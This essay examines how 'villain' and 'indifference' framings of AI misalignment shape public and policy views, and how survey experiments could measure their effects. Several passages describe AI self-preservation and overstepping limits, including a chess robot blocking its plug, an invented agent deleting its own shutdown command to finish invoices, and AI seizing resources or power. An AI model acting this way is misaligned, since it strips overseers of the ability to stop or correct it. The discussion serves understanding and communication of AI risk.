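# How villain and indifference framings of AI misalignment shape public and policymaker understanding

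## The two pictures of dangerous AI and how their effects are measured

AI misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Many researchers think a capable enough system with the wrong goal could do enormous harm, and some take existential risk seriously, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People commonly explain this danger to the public in one of two ways. In the villain framing, the machine turns on humanity because it hates people or wants to rule them. In the indifference framing, the machine harms people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.

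The choice between these descriptions may change what listeners believe, how likely they think the danger is, and which laws they would support, or it may change very little. A *framing effect* is a change in opinion caused by how an issue is described, and social scientists have ways to measure it.

### The two framings

The *villain framing* describes dangerous AI as hostile to humans, usually with human-like motives such as hatred, revenge or a wish to dominate. The *indifference framing* describes dangerous AI as pursuing a goal that doesn't include human welfare, so that harm is a side effect of pursuing the goal or a means to it.

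A toy formula makes the difference more exact. Suppose a system picks whichever action scores highest on

$$U = G + wH$$

where *G* is how far the system achieves its goal, *H* is human welfare, and *w* is the weight that human welfare carries. Hatred is a negative *w*: the system will give up some of its goal to make people worse off. Indifference is *w* = 0. (A wish to dominate fits the formula less neatly, since there the goal *G* is itself about people.) A system with *w* = 0 harms people only where the harm pays, but if people stand in its way, or use resources that it could use, the harm may pay everywhere. Someone watching from outside could then find it hard to tell zero from a negative number.

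| | Villain framing | Indifference framing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's motive | Hatred, revenge or a wish to rule | Whatever goal it has; people carry no weight in it |
| Does it need a human-like mind? | Usually yes, since it has to resent or despise someone | No, it only has to choose actions by their results |
| Warning sign | Defiance, threats, contempt for people | Good work by unwanted means, such as dodging a shutdown or hoarding resources |
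| Remedy | Keep weapons out of its reach, keep the means to defeat it, or don't build it | Get the goal right before the system becomes powerful, and test what it does when someone tries to stop it |

### Robots, HAL and Skynet

The villain picture of AI is about a century old. Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that gave English the word "robot", is about factory-made artificial workers who revolt. One of them, Radius, has a better brain than the rest. He refuses to work and announces, "I want to be master over people." Dr. Gall, one of the factory's scientists, examines him, finds his heart fluttering like a human one, and no longer believes he is a robot. When another character suggests that the robots' hatred may also make them more like human beings, Gall replies, "That too is progress." The play's premise is that robots begin to hate as they become human.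 The humans' countermeasures follow from this premise. They plan to bargain with the rebels by withholding the secret of robot manufacture, and later to build "National Robots" of different colours and languages who will hate one another and leave mankind alone.

*R.U.R.* also contains a quieter catastrophe that people retell much less often, in which nobody acts out of hatred. Women have stopped bearing children, and Gall says this is because robots have made people superfluous. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments order more robots for their armies.

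HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills all but one of the astronauts aboard. It starts killing only after reading the lips of two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it, and it tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Audiences nonetheless remember HAL as a murderer with a calm voice.

The best-known AI villain is Skynet, from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. *Reason* magazine's review, *The Terminator*, describes Skynet as a military AI that becomes sentient, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks, first with the world's nuclear arsenal and then with an army of metal robots that can pass for human.

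### Paperclips, chess and atoms

Philosophers and computer scientists developed the picture of AI as indifferent, partly to correct the picture of AI as a villain. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and warned that thinking of it as a kind of person can lead to many mistakes. He argued that a superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to revolt, or might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In the second case, it would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In his example, this happens because a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake.

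Bostrom argues that a system has reason to resist rewriting its top goal if the change would make that goal less likely to be achieved. This applies whether the goal is friendly or disastrous. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen deliberately because the goal carries little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so the harm cannot come from anything sinister in the goal itself.

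Five years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", defined as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His running example is a chess-playing robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) sets out the argument roughly as follows. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It will therefore try to improve itself, since a better algorithm will help with everything it does afterwards. It will protect its goals from alteration, because a future self with other goals would work against the present ones. It will resist being switched off, because the robot cannot play chess while it is off. It will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it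 will "not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them.

A made-up example shows how a system could protect itself from being shut off without fearing death or considering its owner. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner unplugs it, and there is a 50 percent chance that the owner will unplug it. Blocking the socket would cut that chance to 10 percent but take up time in which the robot could have won ten games. Blocking gains 400 games on average and loses ten, so a system that maximises expected wins blocks the socket.

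*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects to the chess example because a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space. The program looks through moves, and the plug isn't one of them. That seems right about ordinary chess software. The objection is weaker against the general argument, which concerns systems able to model the effects of their actions in the world, but Omohundro chose the example and it does invite the reply. His argument has no villain, but it still made some people angry. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members at his talks on their feet, red in the face and screaming.

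The most quotable version of the indifference picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it has other uses for the atoms people are made of. Early in the chapter, he warns against anthropomorphism, or expecting human traits in things that are not human. He gives the example of Agent Smith, an artificial intelligence in *The Matrix* who seems unemotional at first but later shows a human look of disgust.

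Yudkowsky also recounts an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996) that bears on whether audiences can take in the indifference framing. People who professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once retold stories involving God or answered questions about them. In doing so, they described a being in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group read matching stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. They also described it in strongly human-like terms, though less so than the readers of the God stories. The study did not concern danger and is thirty years old, so it can't show how people now hear warnings about AI. But it does raise the possibility that readers may picture a villain even when a writer carefully describes an indifferent optimiser.

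### Where the border blurs

Skynet, the standard AI villain, attacks because it sees humans as a threat to its survival. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it launches a nuclear attack right after its operators panic and try to shut it down, much as Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off. Skynet seems to value its survival for its own sake, while the chess robot protects itself only because it can't win games when it is off, but probably few viewers would notice this difference.

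Some accounts of indifferent AI also use villain imagery. Omohundro based his argument on goals and probabilities, but he still told his audience that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He also credited a colleague with the idea that a system in a conflict might gain by giving itself a desire for revenge. It would add to its own goals that of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the system itself, and then let its opponents know, because a credible threat of revenge deters attack. Such a machine would start with *w* = 0 and become vengeful for purely practical reasons.

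*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) draws the line by intent instead. It sorts scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If they did not, the omnicide is unintentional. If they did, the taxonomy classifies the scenario by who held the intent, using the first category that fits from states, institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI itself, in that order. So when governments hard-code red lines into drone fleets and the fleets escalate into a world war, this counts as intentional omnicide by states, even though machines do the fighting. An intent to kill some people is enough, as in the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murder that kills bystanders is still murder.

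In three of the five categories, the intent belongs to humans. The villain and indifference framings are of little use for these categories because both are about the machine's motive. A survey that offers people only those two framings leaves out much of what experts worry about.

The two remaining categories resemble the two framings, but their stories don't fit them neatly. In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they earn more, and most people starve. Yet when some humans protest violently, machines kill them "as pests". The scenario of intentional omnicide by AI starts with a social media system that has picked up human-like desires to survive and thrive because its developers trained it to imitate people. It ends with AI systems harvesting the living world, humans included, as building material and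 fuel. This outcome matches Yudkowsky's line about atoms, which describes indifference, but Critch and Tsimerman classify it as intentional. Their classification is reasonable because a machine can intend a death without hating anyone, as a person does who sets a mousetrap. Intent to kill and hostility are therefore separate, though everyday speech often treats them as the same.

According to the paper, policy debates keep returning to the question "But how?", and some shared belief that omnicide is plausible must exist before anyone can organise to prevent it. The concrete scenarios are meant to create that belief in readers. They may well do so, but the paper doesn't test it.

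### One event told twice

Consider an invented event. A company gives an AI agent the task of clearing 4,000 invoices by Friday. On Thursday night, with 900 still to go, a scheduled maintenance command is due to shut the agent down until Monday. The agent has permission to edit the schedule. It deletes the command and finishes the invoices. In the villain framing, with the words that carry the motive in bold:

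> The AI discovered that its **masters** were about to **kill** it. **Desperate to survive**, it **secretly sabotaged** its own off switch, **defied** the engineers and kept running until it **got what it wanted**.

And in the indifference framing:

> The AI's task was **to clear every invoice by Friday**. A shutdown on Thursday would have left 900 undone. Deleting the shutdown command would let the AI clear more, and **nothing in the task gave any weight to** the engineers' ability to stop it. The AI deleted the command and finished the invoices.

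Both versions describe the same file edit. In the first, nearly every verb implies that the agent has a mind or a life. "Kill" implies that the agent is alive, and "defied" implies that it understood an order and rejected it. The adverb "secretly" implies that the agent hid something it merely did not report. Wording that gives an AI system human traits in this way is called anthropomorphic language. The second version states the motive in two dull phrases about the task, and a skimming reader could miss both.

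Press coverage sometimes turns the indifference framing into the villain framing. In a 2014 paper, Omohundro described a chess robot that develops an "instrumental subgoal" of preventing its own unplugging and, if the roboticist keeps trying, of "permanently stopping the roboticist", a phrase already close to the villain framing. An article reposted by Hot Air as *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) concluded that greater logic makes a robot readier to "fight you to the death". The press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, compared the argument to a Terminator plot. An article in Scientific American uses both framings within a few lines. It explains that a coffee-fetching robot would disable its off switch as a matter of logic, because the robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, but it also calls this tendency "a wish to preserve its own existence".

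### Measuring what the framings do

A *survey experiment* can test whether the first invoice story alarms people more than the second. The researcher randomly assigns participants to read one version or the other, then asks everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should on average be alike in age, politics and taste in films, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the texts. Comparing both groups with a third that reads nothing about AI shows whether either story changed people's answers.

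Random assignment alone doesn't show which feature of a text caused an effect. The villain version above is shorter and more vivid, and it leaves out the invoices. If its readers end up more worried, the cause might be the hostile motive, the word "kill", or just livelier prose. Careful experimenters change one feature at a time. They also ask participants afterwards what goal they thought the machine had (a "manipulation check"), which is important if Barrett and Keil's result applies here.

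In a cheaper design, researchers ask people for their opinions, show them a message and ask again. Without a control group, this *pre/post design* gives weak evidence that the message caused any change. Answers can shift because people have reconsidered the question, guessed what the researcher hopes to see, or seen something in the news in between. Even if one message raises concern by ten points, testing it alone doesn't show whether the rival message would have raised it as much.

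Researchers usually report the size of a difference as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the answers:

$$d = \frac{\text{average}_1 - \text{average}_2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If villain readers average 4.3 on a seven-point worry scale, indifference readers average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.2, which is small by convention. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen villain reader would be more worried than a randomly chosen indifference reader about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the framing had no effect. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes around 400 people per group, so a small study that finds no difference may have had too few people to detect one.

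A *Bayes factor* helps to tell "no effect" from "not enough data". It states how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another:

$$BF = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{an effect})}$$

A factor of 7 in this form means that the data were seven times as probable if the framing had no effect as if it had one. The factor depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. Suppose an experiment with 400 people per group finds *d* = 0.02. Compared with a hypothesis that predicts effects of around half a standard deviation, in either direction, the data favour no effect by about 7 to 1. If the predicted effects are around a tenth of a standard deviation, the same data favour no effect by less than 2 to 1, which is hardly evidence. A study can therefore provide evidence against large framing effects while leaving open whether there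 are small ones.

The results also depend on which outcome the questions measure. *Belief* is what a person takes the danger to be, such as a rebellion or a badly chosen goal. *Perceived plausibility* is how likely or believable the person finds that danger. *Policy support* is what the person wants a government or company to do. A framing could easily change one of these without changing the others, or move two of them in opposite directions. Someone might learn from a villain story that AI danger means killer robots, decide that killer robots are implausible, and still support safety tests because they distrust technology companies.

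People who share the indifference picture can still disagree about policy. Bostrom concluded in 2003, from that picture and some assumptions about other technologies, that humanity would minimise its overall risk by building superintelligence with great care and "as soon as possible". In 2014 Omohundro advised slowing down, according to Hot Air. A survey that measures only whether people accept the indifference picture therefore doesn't show which policies they support.

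Support for a policy also doesn't show how much people care about the issue. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks are important. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. A voter may strongly support a law on AI testing but name food prices as the most important problem.

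## Should communicators reject or use the Terminator comparison?

In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper, who covers AI risk, whether that was for real. Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject because people who picture those robots will find the danger ridiculous. A year later, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, by the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022), proposed the opposite answer, that Skynet is what people who worry about AI are worried about, apart from the time travel.

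Piper and skluug both want listeners to take the danger seriously, but they disagree about how listeners respond to a comparison with a film they already know. An experiment could measure that response, but the two sides have mostly argued about it instead.

### The case against the comparison

Many of the best-known rejections come from people who think the danger is real. In his Scientific American article about the coffee-fetching robot, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell dismissed Hollywood's evil machine consciousness as "just silly". *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, published by AI Impacts, quotes him as saying that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He argues that a machine may make decisions using values that don't match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that a capable enough system will prefer to keep itself running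 and acquire resources, even if it has no feelings.

Stephen Hawking made the same point in an online question session that Tegmark (2015) reposted as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher wrote that every class on AI led to "The Terminator Conversation" and asked whether it was naive to discount the layperson's "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will still let the water cover an anthill.

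*The Top Myths About Advanced AI* uses the same ant analogy. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and had Hawking on its scientific advisory board. The page divides the Hollywood story into three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots. A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to its target. A dangerous system doesn't need a metal body, because an internet connection would let it outsmart financial markets or pay people to do its work.

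AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, written for newcomers, answers no. The worry it describes is that AI will have goals mostly unrelated to people and will harm them when they get in the way, for reasons that are "not personal". Eliezer Yudkowsky said more bluntly in a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris that everyone on every side was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sane was suggesting that computer chips would break the laws of physics to start wishing people ill.

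Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that "Will AI hate humanity?" is the wrong question. Talk of desire, fear or resentment may be convenient, they write, but it makes the danger seem to depend on a machine developing human-like hostility. Badly specified objectives, harmful users and unsafe institutional incentives can all produce dangerous behaviour without any hostility. Someone who asks only about hatred may overlook these causes.

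Put together, these writers' points make roughly this argument:

1. Listeners who hear "like the Terminator" conclude that the danger depends on a machine becoming conscious or hating people.
2. Many of them doubt that a machine could do either.
3. People who think a danger depends on something impossible dismiss the danger.
4. In fact the danger depends on neither consciousness nor hatred.
5. So the comparison leads many listeners to dismiss the danger for a reason that has no bearing on it.

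If the argument is right, the damage could be large. Someone who believes that a catastrophe *D* can't happen without a hostile machine *H* has to accept, if they are consistent, that

$$P(D) \le P(H)$$

A listener who thinks an AI catastrophe requires hostile machines, and gives hostile machines a 2 percent chance, can give the catastrophe at most a 2 percent chance, however much they learn about what AI can do. To go higher, they would have to be convinced either that machines are more likely to become hostile or that a catastrophe doesn't require hostility. Russell and Hawking make the second argument.

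Most of what these writers offer supports that claim about machines. Their argument also depends on how audiences react, and the evidence for that is anecdotal. Piper gives an impression of people's reactions, and a teacher describes some lively classes. The Future of Life Institute observes that many AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines about robots rising up, but AI researchers are an unusual audience.

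One recent reader doesn't fit the argument very well. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. They evidently expected questions about motive, because the *Resources for Chapter 5* page on the book's companion website lists "What motive would AI have for wiping us out?" among the questions the book covers. A critic in Mind Matters (2025) summarizes them as arguing that AI systems will develop and pursue their own goals, and adds that it's "not so much that the Terminator will hate us". The critic understood that hatred wasn't the point but still called the machine the Terminator. This is only one reader, who had a whole book to draw on, but the case shows that someone can use the Terminator image without thinking the danger is that AI will hate us.

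### The case for it

skluug's argument starts from a two-step summary of AI risk. People may eventually build AI that is more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. Both statements are plausible on their face, skluug argues, which is why so many writers have built stories on them. A listener who brings up *Terminator* has therefore already grasped the basic problem, and the expert who replies "no, nothing like that" makes the listener feel stupid for having understood.

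According to skluug, Skynet acts to protect itself in the *Terminator* films, not out of hatred. Critics who complain about spontaneous malice may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where the artificial antagonist calls humanity a plague. If so, Piper and Yudkowsky are correcting a misconception that isn't in the *Terminator* films, though audiences may still read hatred into them.

Yglesias sided with skluug in the spring of 2022, in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He points out that the two films explain the attack differently. He interprets the first as giving Skynet some kind of instruction to eliminate threats, and Skynet decides that all humans are threats, which is close to a textbook case of a badly specified goal. In *Terminator 2* the humans really are a threat, because they panic and try to shut the system down. Yglesias adds that Skynet "can't achieve its goals if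 it's dead", which is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Yglesias supplies this reasoning himself, since Skynet simply fights back in the dialogue he quotes. Viewers who already know the argument can easily find it in the film, but it is less certain that other viewers do.

skluug also accuses the critics of dishonesty. Most of them, the blogger suspects, reason roughly as follows: people think *Terminator* is silly, I don't want people to think AI risk is silly, so I will say that AI risk is not like *Terminator*. skluug calls this "fundamentally dishonest", because a speaker in a good-faith discussion should care first about whether the message is true. It is also short-sighted. People find the plot silly largely because it involves an AI exterminating humanity. A speaker who denies the resemblance and then describes an AI exterminating humanity will leave the audience wondering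 whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

Keeping a distance from the film can also lead to errors. skluug cites a *Vox* article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the more violent one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. When a reader pointed this out, Christiano agreed that it was a mistake. He had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and he said that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether the misreading had led to the article's theme or the other way around.

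Even AISafety.info concedes "some vague similarities" between fiction and what researchers worry about. It lists a sudden jump in intelligence, a shift from answering questions to acting independently, a system's growing knowledge of its own situation, and a seizure of power by a system that had been behaving well for strategic reasons. This list is a fair outline of Skynet's story without the consciousness and hatred.

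A famous film might also get people interested in AI risk. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that work on asteroid preparedness won lasting political support after people saw a comet hit Jupiter and *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. The example is suggestive, but the films' effect can't be separated from that of the real impact. skluug also admits that Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other catastrophic risks. A famous film can also make people take a risk less seriously. The interviewer who introduces Russell in Air Mail's *The View from Here* in August 2026 wonders whether Hollywood had lulled people into thinking of runaway machines as just science fiction.

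Yglesias makes a more practical case for the comparison. Most people will never read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but pop culture reaches nearly everyone. He also thinks the films teach something about policy. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor destroys the research behind Skynet, but Skynet arrives anyway in the third film. He attributes this to military rivalry, since no great power will stop developing such systems while its adversaries continue. He suggests that a safety researcher who is asked whether the worry is like *Terminator* should say "Basically!", then explain that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, and then describe a defence system that decides humanity is the threat.

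Yglesias's evidence that the films work is weaker. He quotes a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, says that an all-powerful, uncontrollable AI is "not going to happen". Yglesias argues that if complacent researchers find the films so annoying, worried researchers should embrace them. But the annoyance shows only that these researchers think the films frighten people. They could be wrong about that, or the films could frighten people without giving them any idea of what to do. Yglesias himself says he isn't sure that public awareness matters much.

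### What the replies changed

skluug's post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In *followup on terminator*, skluug quotes the best replies and gives ground on several points.

One of skluug's arguments was that rejecting the comparison is dishonest. A commenter called Mauricio replied that many messages reach busy people who are still deciding whether an idea deserves a good-faith discussion. AI risk resembles the film in some ways and not in others, so a speaker can stress the differences without saying anything false. skluug agreed that the charge had been "too idealistic", since whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective. That seems right, but it equally weakens the critics' argument that the comparison is inaccurate. "Yes, like Skynet" and "no, not like the Terminator" can both be honest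 answers, so communicators need some other reason to choose between them.

Mauricio also thought that the people most likely to lose interest were the ones who mattered most, machine-learning engineers and policy staff. They tend to be practical, many are already sceptical, and they may conclude that the speaker is worried because of a film. skluug was thinking of ordinary citizens, whose support a democracy would need before spending heavily on the problem, and argued that a single "holy shit" may be worth more than ten reactions of "that seems reasonable". But skluug also saw a weakness in this plan, because public interest in climate change followed agreement among experts, which AI risk lacked.

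skluug called the killer robots the most glaring hole in the post. A commenter, Gavin, wrote that the main problem with the film is the false idea that the danger is concentrated in androids. Others added that the risk comes from intelligence itself, and that the films spend hours showing people winning physical fights they would never get to have with a far smarter opponent. On this account, the comparison could convince someone that AI catastrophe is plausible but leave them wrongly thinking the answer is to keep guns away from robots.

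Aryeh Englander, who had pitched AI risk to many people, reported the opposite of what Piper feared. Mentioning the film made the danger feel real to them instead of like an abstract thought experiment, and didn't seem to make it less plausible. Most people easily set aside the time travel and the humanoid robots, especially if he pointed out the differences at once. He also admitted that he had repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before he watched *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed when he saw how close the film came to the real concern.

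Another commenter, timunderwood, proposed testing messages on audiences the way marketing firms do. MaxRa was sceptical, arguing that the important audience is fairly smart people and that longer posts and conversations already bring in comments about whether the arguments make sense. But those comments come from people who kept reading, so they leave out anyone who thought "killer robots" and closed the page.

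There is another reason to want a test. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Astral Codex Ten (2025) describes a neighbouring dispute about whether to warn people moderately or bluntly. Each side honestly believes its own message, and each side, "coincidentally", also thinks its message is better public relations. The same coincidence runs through the argument about *Terminator*. (The two disputes are separate, though. Yudkowsky is about as blunt as anyone, and he rejects the comparison.)

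### Does fear of AI project human drives onto machines?

Some sceptics think the fear of AI is itself anthropomorphic. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quotes two of them. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" by assuming that clever robots would want to depose their masters. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, said there was no reason for AI systems to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy unless people built them in.

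A biologist put a more careful version to Hawking in the 2015 session that Tegmark reposted. The biologist argued that living things compete for resources because selection favoured those that reproduced most, and asked why AI would compete when no such process has shaped it. Hawking agreed that people should not assume AI will have an evolved creature's goals. But he added, citing Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent system will probably develop a drive to survive and gain resources as a step towards whatever goal it has.

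Russell gives Pinker and LeCun the same answer. Nobody has to build in self-preservation, because it will arise as a subgoal of any objective people do build in. An AI that is indifferent to people can therefore still come into conflict with them. This argument doesn't show that an AI would be jealous or enjoy ruling, so the sceptics are right to reject the villain, but they are wrong to think that doing so removes the danger.

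Russell's "any objective" is too strong, however. Sienicki and Sienicki state the condition more exactly. Let *V* be the result a system can expect, scored by whatever criterion it uses to choose its actions. The criterion favours staying on when

$$V(\text{continue}) > V(\text{stop})$$

An AI system may have no incentive to avoid being shut down. Its task may be finished, another system may take over, or its objective may favour accepting an authorised shutdown. Even if a trained system has the incentive, it might not act on it or might have no means to. The mathematical results on power-seeking concern ideal decision-makers in certain kinds of environment and don't show that every trained system will seek power.

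Russell's own proposal in Scientific American is an exception. He suggested building machines that aim to satisfy human values but are uncertain what those values are. A made-up example shows why this changes the incentive. A robot has a plan, and its owner has a 40 percent chance of pressing the off switch, which scores zero. If the robot has a fixed objective, it scores the completed plan at 10 whatever the owner thinks. If it is uncertain, it gives the plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20, and it expects the owner to press the switch exactly when the plan is bad.

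| | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a fixed objective | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 10 |
| Robot uncertain about human values | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |

The robot with a fixed objective disables its off switch, while the robot that is uncertain about its objective leaves the switch working if its owner can recognise a bad plan. So whether a machine protects itself depends on how people design it, and neither robot has anything like an alpha male's ambition.

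The projection objection is a reason for communicators to be careful with the film. A listener who pictures a resentful Skynet can raise the objection, and it will be correct about that picture. A speaker who uses the comparison therefore needs the reply about subgoals ready. That reply is hard to give without sliding back into talk of feelings. Russell himself writes that the machine will "have those emotions anyway", and the magazine illustrated his article with a robot hand holding a human skull.

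### What each side predicts

A survey experiment could put both sides at risk. Every participant reads the same short account of a system that harms people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. Only the opening sentence differs between groups:

- **No film:** the account starts straight away.
- **Plain yes:** "This is like *The Terminator*."
- **Qualified yes:** "This is like Skynet in *The Terminator*, without the time travel or the androids."
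- **No:** "This is nothing like *The Terminator*."

Some days earlier, participants say in a separate survey how likely they think it is that a machine could ever hate people. Asking this separately keeps the question from revealing the study's purpose.

| Outcome | Critics of the comparison predict | Defenders predict |
|---|---|---|
| The motive readers give the machine | After a yes, more readers answer that it hates people | After a yes, no more readers answer "hatred" than in the no-film group |
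| Perceived plausibility | Lower after a yes than after a no, mainly among people who doubt that machines can hate | At least as high after a yes as after a no |
| Preferred remedy | A yes shifts support from testing AI systems to banning armed robots | The qualified yes causes no such shift |
| Wish to read more | No higher after a yes | Higher after a yes |

The critics' argument fails if accepting the Terminator comparison doesn't make readers attribute hatred to the machine, or if it does but they find the danger just as plausible. If accepting the comparison with qualifications makes the danger seem less plausible than rejecting it does, the defenders' argument fails. They couldn't blame the androids for that result, because the qualified answer already excludes the androids from the comparison.

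A drop in plausibility wouldn't prove the critics right about the cause, because any film comparison might make a warning sound silly, whatever the machine's motive. If so, plausibility should fall about equally among people who doubt that machines can hate and people who don't. A fifth group could read a comparison with HAL, who kills to protect a mission. If that comparison lowers plausibility as much as the Skynet one, without making readers attribute hatred to the machine, then the problem is fiction in general, and correcting people's idea of the motive won't help much.

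These comparisons need a large study. About 400 people per group are enough to detect a difference of *d* = 0.2 between two openings. Reliably detecting whether that difference is 0.2 larger among doubters than among everyone else takes about four times as many people, or 1,600 per group if half of them are doubters. A study that size could usually also rule out differences between openings of more than 0.1 standard deviations. If it did, both sides would have overestimated how much the film matters, and a speaker could give whichever answer seems truer.

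The choice of participants also matters because Mauricio's prediction is about engineers and policy staff, while skluug's is about ordinary citizens. Both could be correct. A sample of the general public could refute skluug's prediction but wouldn't test Mauricio's. That would require recruiting professionals, who are much harder to find in large numbers.

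## Do both pictures draw attention away from nearer harms?

Both sides of the argument about *Terminator* want the public to hear that AI could destroy humanity. Two other groups would rather campaigners led with something else, whether they portray AI as malicious or indifferent. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does and the companies responsible for it. Some campaign strategists think the extreme risk is real but expect stories about jobs and children to get more people to act.

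The critics claim that the more people hear about extinction, the less attention they pay to biased software or lost jobs. Even if that is wrong, the strategists' claim could be true, because it is about action rather than attention.

### Who is missing from the story

Neither version of the invoice story mentions who allowed the agent to edit its own shutdown schedule. Someone who objects to both versions might tell it like this:

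> Managers at a company gave an AI agent permission to change its shutdown schedule. The agent deleted the shutdown command. Nobody checked the log that night, and the company had no procedure for detecting the change.

The file edit is the same, but a reader of this version will probably ask about the managers.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this kind of complaint in Scientific American in 2023, under a headline urging readers to focus on AI's real harm "over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They summarise it as the charges that extinction talk diverts attention from demonstrated harms by dwelling on speculative future abilities, and that it suits the interests of technology companies.

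Gebru is more direct about motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she sees the extinction story as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and that she questions the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it. An opinion essay in Undark suggests that AI builders benefit from this diversion because warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with the harms they already cause. The essay rates the risks of catastrophe as low, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket", and so dismisses both the villain and the chain of unlucky accidents.

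A large technology company has also used the critics' argument, which complicates the claim that extinction talk serves the industry. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserve people's full attention, and he was sceptical about futuristic predictions.

Other critics say less about motives. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that existential threats take the focus "away from things that are really important right now". She also rejected the indifference picture, saying she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, that "Fearmongering narratives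 about existential risks are not constructive." Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed both Hollywood and the literature on superintelligence for drawing attention from pressing issues. One humanities scholar said that books by Bostrom and Tegmark contain "wonderful stories", which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

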